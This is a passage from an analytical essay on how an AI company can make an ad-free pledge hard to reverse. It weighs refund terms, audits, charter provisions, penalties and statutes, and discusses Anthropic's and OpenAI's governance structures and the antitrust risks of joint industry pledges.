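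That duty gives the directors a good answer to a shareholder who argues that they should drop the ad-free pledge to make more money. It gives customers very little protection, since directors could weigh the same interests and decide that ads would bring Claude to more people. The founders' control of most ordinary votes also limits what new shareholders can demand, though a falling share price can still influence the founders.

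Anthropic seems to have written its S-1 with these worries in mind. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does. That is narrower than the promise to pause that Anthropic made in its first safety policy, but it may be a more reliable guide to what the company will do, because investors could sue if it misrepresented its plans to them.

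## Ways to make a pledge costly to reverse

Courts and agencies punish false statements more readily than honest changes of plan. A company that wants customers to believe its promise therefore has to take steps in advance to make the promise hard to reverse. Its options range from a refund clause, which costs little, to a law that only a legislature can repeal.

### Terms in the customer's contract

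Harbor's owner could agree to give subscribers 90 days' notice of any ads and to refund the unused part of their subscriptions. Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 already requires something similar. If a supplier makes a digital service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually end the contract and get back what she paid for the remaining period.

Refunds would cost Harbor's owner little. If subscribers have six months left on average, each could claim $100. Even if 15% of the ten million subscribers claimed it, the owner would pay $150 million once and earn $500 million a year from ads. The owner could also delete the refund term before announcing the ads, unless the contract bars changes to that term until each current subscription ends.

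A company gains less from reversing a pledge if it has also promised to keep old data under the old terms. Harbor would have to label each conversation with the terms in force when the user wrote it, and keep conversations from before the change out of the new ad system. The FTC imposed a rule like this on Gateway Learning, and Anthropic adopted one for dormant chats in 2025. Such a promise would do little to stop ads, because the company could choose a tent ad based on one new question about camping.

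### Audits and technical limits

An outside audit makes it more likely that someone notices a breach, which matters most for promises that users can't check. Unlike outside researchers, an auditor with access to ChatGPT could ask OpenAI to run the same model with the ad system disconnected, then compare the recommendations. The auditor would also need the training data to find influence that entered through training.

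Audits can miss serious problems, though. Facebook's 2012 FTC order required regular outside assessments of its privacy program. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook hired and paid PwC. An auditor with a fixed term and the right to publish its findings would be harder to ignore.

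A company can also design a product so that the company can't read what people type. Signal does this for messages, but an AI assistant has to process a question to answer it. In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, whose servers are designed to process AI requests without storing them or letting employees see them. Apple publishes the servers' software, and iPhones won't send requests to a server running anything else. Apple could release new software that stores requests, but researchers could inspect it and publicize the change.

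A sealed server, which keeps anyone at the company from reading conversations, protects a promise about data much better than a promise about ads, because the server itself could still use a conversation to choose an ad. Sealing the server also makes misuse harder to catch, and catching misuse was Anthropic's reason for storing business customers' data in June 2026.

### Putting the promise in the charter

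Ello, a social network launched in August 2014, became a public benefit corporation that October to lock in its promise to stay ad-free. Ello (2014) announced that its charter barred it from making money by selling ads or user data, and that any new owner would have to comply. The investors who had just put in $5.5 million signed a letter supporting the charter. Ello's founder told The New York Times that "no investor can force us" to take an attractive financial deal (*Ello Enshrines Ad-Free Status in Its Charter*, 2014). The following year, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter promised in its charter that it would "never sell user data to third parties", according to Engadget's *Kickstarter is legally obliged to give back to society* (2015).

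A charter is easier to change than these announcements suggested. The Conversation's *Ello's public benefit status won't be enough* pointed out that a supermajority of Ello's shareholders could remove the ban. They might then sell their shares, presumably at a higher price. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority for such a change unless the charter requires a larger one.

Users can't enforce the charter either. In Delaware, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2015) said the company has to report on its public benefit only every two years, though Kickstarter's separate certification required annual reports.

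Ello never had the chance to earn much from advertising before it closed in 2023, so its charter is weak evidence of whether such a ban would hold when advertising would be lucrative. The Conversation had predicted that the shared views and contracts of Ello's founders and investors would matter more than the company's legal status.

### Penalties and statutes

A company can agree to pay someone else if it breaks its pledge. Enel, an Italian energy company, sold bonds that required it to pay investors an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest if it missed a climate target. It missed its 2023 emissions target and had to pay the higher rate. Bondholders had a reason to check the result because they were entitled to the extra interest, whereas hardly anyone noticed when the firms studied by Jiang and colleagues let their targets disappear.

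To deter a company from breaking its pledge, the penalty has to be at least as large as what the company would gain. If ads would bring Harbor $500 million a year for ten years, they are worth about $3.9 billion today at a 5% discount rate, and few companies would set aside that much in advance. Harbor's owner could instead promise to give away any ad revenue, so that the penalty grows with the revenue.

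A statute is the strongest option because the company can't repeal it. The BBC is subject to a comparable rule in its agreement with the British government, which prevents it from funding its domestic public services through advertising without a minister's approval. Managers who are short of money can't drop that rule, but the government can change it, and the BBC's current charter expires at the end of 2027. For AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A legislature could similarly require a company that sells an "ad-free" assistant to keep it ad-free for a fixed period.

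The table applies these devices to Harbor's promise of no ads.

| Device | Who can enforce it | How the owner can get out | Effect on ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and refund | Subscribers | Pay the refunds | A delay of a few months |
| Old data under old terms | Users and consumer agencies | Ask users to agree to new terms | Ads use only newer conversations |
| Outside audit | Nobody, unless a contract or order requires it | Replace the auditor | Hidden placements become easier to find |
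| Technical limits | Users' devices | Release new software | Almost none |
| Charter provision | Shareholders | Win a shareholder vote | No ads until the vote |
| Penalty to a third party | The recipient | Pay | Little or no profit while the payments last |
| Statute | Public officials, and users if the law allows | Persuade the legislature | No ads, perhaps from rivals either |

### A clause that would bind

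Harbor's owner could combine several of these devices in one agreement with its users and a charity.

> (1) Harbor will not show advertising in the Assistant on any plan, or to people without an account. (2) "Advertising" means anything the Assistant displays, recommends or ranks higher because someone other than the user has given or promised Harbor something of value. It includes paid placement in shopping results and agents sponsored by a business. (3) Harbor will pass on to the user any commission or referral fee it receives for a purchase made through the Assistant. (4) Harbor will not use conversations to choose advertising anywhere else, or let others do so. (5) Harbor may end this promise only after emailing every user 12 months in advance. It will refund the unused part of any subscription on request, and it will never use conversations from before the end date to choose advertising.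 (6) For the first three years in which it shows advertising, Harbor will pay all the resulting revenue to the charity. (7) Harbor will not transfer the Assistant, its users' conversations or control of the company to anyone who has not accepted this agreement in writing. (8) Users and the charity may each enforce this agreement. Harbor may not change it without the charity's written consent.

The definition in clause 2 depends on whether someone paid, so the owner couldn't avoid it by calling the ads "sponsored suggestions". It excludes Harbor's notices about its own subscriptions, because nobody else pays for those. The word "because" would be the hardest part to apply. For example, Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic adopted this clause, Claude could still recommend an Amazon product on its merits, but an auditor might have to establish whether the investment had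 influenced the recommendation.

Clause 3 removes the incentive to recommend new shoes for a commission. Clause 4 prohibits the company from using conversations to choose ads in its other apps, a practice Meta follows.

Under clauses 5 and 6, Harbor would earn nothing from ads for four years after announcing them. With that delay, ads would be unprofitable over ten years, at a 5% discount rate, if about 15% of subscribers left, rather than 25%. The delay would matter more to a company that urgently needed cash.

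The charity signs the agreement so that Harbor can't release itself by rewriting its terms of service. Hobbes objected to promises made to oneself for this reason: whoever makes one can also cancel it. American courts often refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach of contract. Harbor's owner could argue that clause 6 instead sets a price for ending the promise lawfully, but a judge might disagree.

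The change-of-owner clause is probably the weakest. A bankruptcy court might let a buyer take the product without the promise. If Harbor is listed on a stock exchange, someone could also gain control by buying shares from investors who never signed anything. Preventing that requires changing the company's voting rules.

### Who could change Anthropic's promise

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026 with voting rules that would make a takeover very difficult. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Public investors can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes between them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the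 board, and the founders' share elects the rest.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. For ads, it is mainly Anthropic's managers and directors. If the managers wanted to put sponsored links in the free version of Claude, they normally wouldn't need a stockholder vote to add the feature, so the founders' special share wouldn't apply. The trustees could object, but to stop the links they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elect.

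The trust's responsibilities are also much broader than advertising. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but does not mention consumer protection. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the directors elected by the trust is Reed Hastings. Hastings defended Netflix's ad-free policy for years before ending it. Loops adds that, before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain decisions, but the examples given, transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, are unrelated to ads.

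The structure does protect Claude's users against a change of ownership, the most common trigger for reversals at earlier technology companies. An advertising company couldn't buy Anthropic's public shares and outvote the founders. Investors who want ad revenue can complain or sell, but they can't elect a director without the founders' support.

That protection depends on the founders staying and agreeing. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the votes attached to their special share are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, Lichtenberg reports. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Both of WhatsApp's founders left within five years of agreeing to sell the company to Facebook, though Anthropic has seven founders.

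The trust can also lose its power. Lawyers who worked on it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Mowshowitz reads the October share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the people running Anthropic hold much of the power to override the body that oversees them.

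### OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's

OpenAI's structure gives its nonprofit more formal power. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that since the restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint every director of the for-profit company, and that a Foundation committee can veto safety decisions. An agreement with state attorneys general also requires the Foundation to focus on safety and security, so OpenAI can't change that requirement alone. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, which makes the nonprofit a less independent check.

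The veto does not cover advertising in general. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT less than three months after the restructuring, while the nonprofit still controlled it. Both companies' structures therefore determine who may change a promise about ads, but they do not protect the promise from being changed.

A body with the formal power to block a decision may be unable to make the block last. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned four days after the firing.

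In a paper that Gioino describes, Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, compare this with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

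Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because investors could dissolve the trust, which should make its trustees more cautious. He said this in June, before the October filing set out the new voting rules. But for a customer relying on a promise, an easy way to remove the trustees is a weakness. Fried's general argument also draws on only three companies, and Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a comparable public dispute.

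### Promising together

A company may be willing to keep a promise only if its rivals make the same one. Suppose Harbor and a competitor would each earn $1 billion a year if both stayed ad-free. If only one introduced ads, it could spend the revenue on a better free version and earn $1.3 billion, while the other earned $700 million. If both had ads, they would earn $900 million each. Each company earns more with ads whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither had ads than if both did. A joint promise would solve this problem if each could trust the other to keep it.

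The agreement might still harm advertisers, who would lose a place to advertise, and free users, who might lose features that ads would have paid for. The US Justice Department objected to a similar harm to advertisers in 1979, when it sued the National Association of Broadcasters over its voluntary television code, which limited commercial time. The department argued that the code's advertising rules restricted competition for advertisers' business. A judge found one of the rules illegal in 1982, and the association abandoned its advertising limits.

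Safety is not an automatic defense either. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that prohibited competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court said it should make that argument to Congress.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 raises the same issue for AI. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case centers on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

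The plaintiffs will probably have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just express similar opinions on the same day. They will also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which may be difficult if it hasn't led any company to release a worse product or delay a better one. Amodei had recognized the legal danger and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether the case could go ahead.

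The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US antitrust law generally protects such joint lobbying. Rivals that want a common limit on ads could therefore face much less legal risk by asking for a statute than by agreeing on the limit privately. A shared standard for labelling ads would also be safer than a joint ban, because each company could still decide how many ads to sell.

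### The case for leaving companies free to change

A company makes a promise before it knows all the effects of keeping it. If Harbor's price turns out to exclude people who would accept ads, a permanent ban on ads would protect subscribers who dislike them but keep out people who can't pay, including many who weren't using Harbor when its owner made the promise.

A binding promise can also make a dangerous mistake hard to correct. If Anthropic had promised every business customer permanent zero data retention on all future models, with no exception for misuse, it might have had to choose between breaking the promise and leaving some attacks undetected.

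Strict liability, which would make a company pay for breaking a pledge whatever its reasons, could discourage companies from making pledges. Meta had promised nothing about AI chats, so it would have owed nothing for using them to choose ads. If Harbor's owner had to pay for every change of policy, its lawyers would probably advise it to promise nothing too. Customers would lose little if only insincere promises disappeared, but an honest company that can't predict its costs five years ahead might also keep quiet.

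These objections are strongest against promises that use the word "never". The owner could promise three years without ads and renew the promise each year, or accept a known price for ending it, as in the model clause. Either would give customers something definite to rely on and leave room to correct a mistake. Having to wait a year or more to introduce ads seems tolerable, since an unpopular ad-free policy is unlikely to endanger anyone. A promise not to store data may need an exception for an attack already under way. The exception should have an expiry date, so that the company can't turn a few days of emergency monitoring into its ordinary policy.
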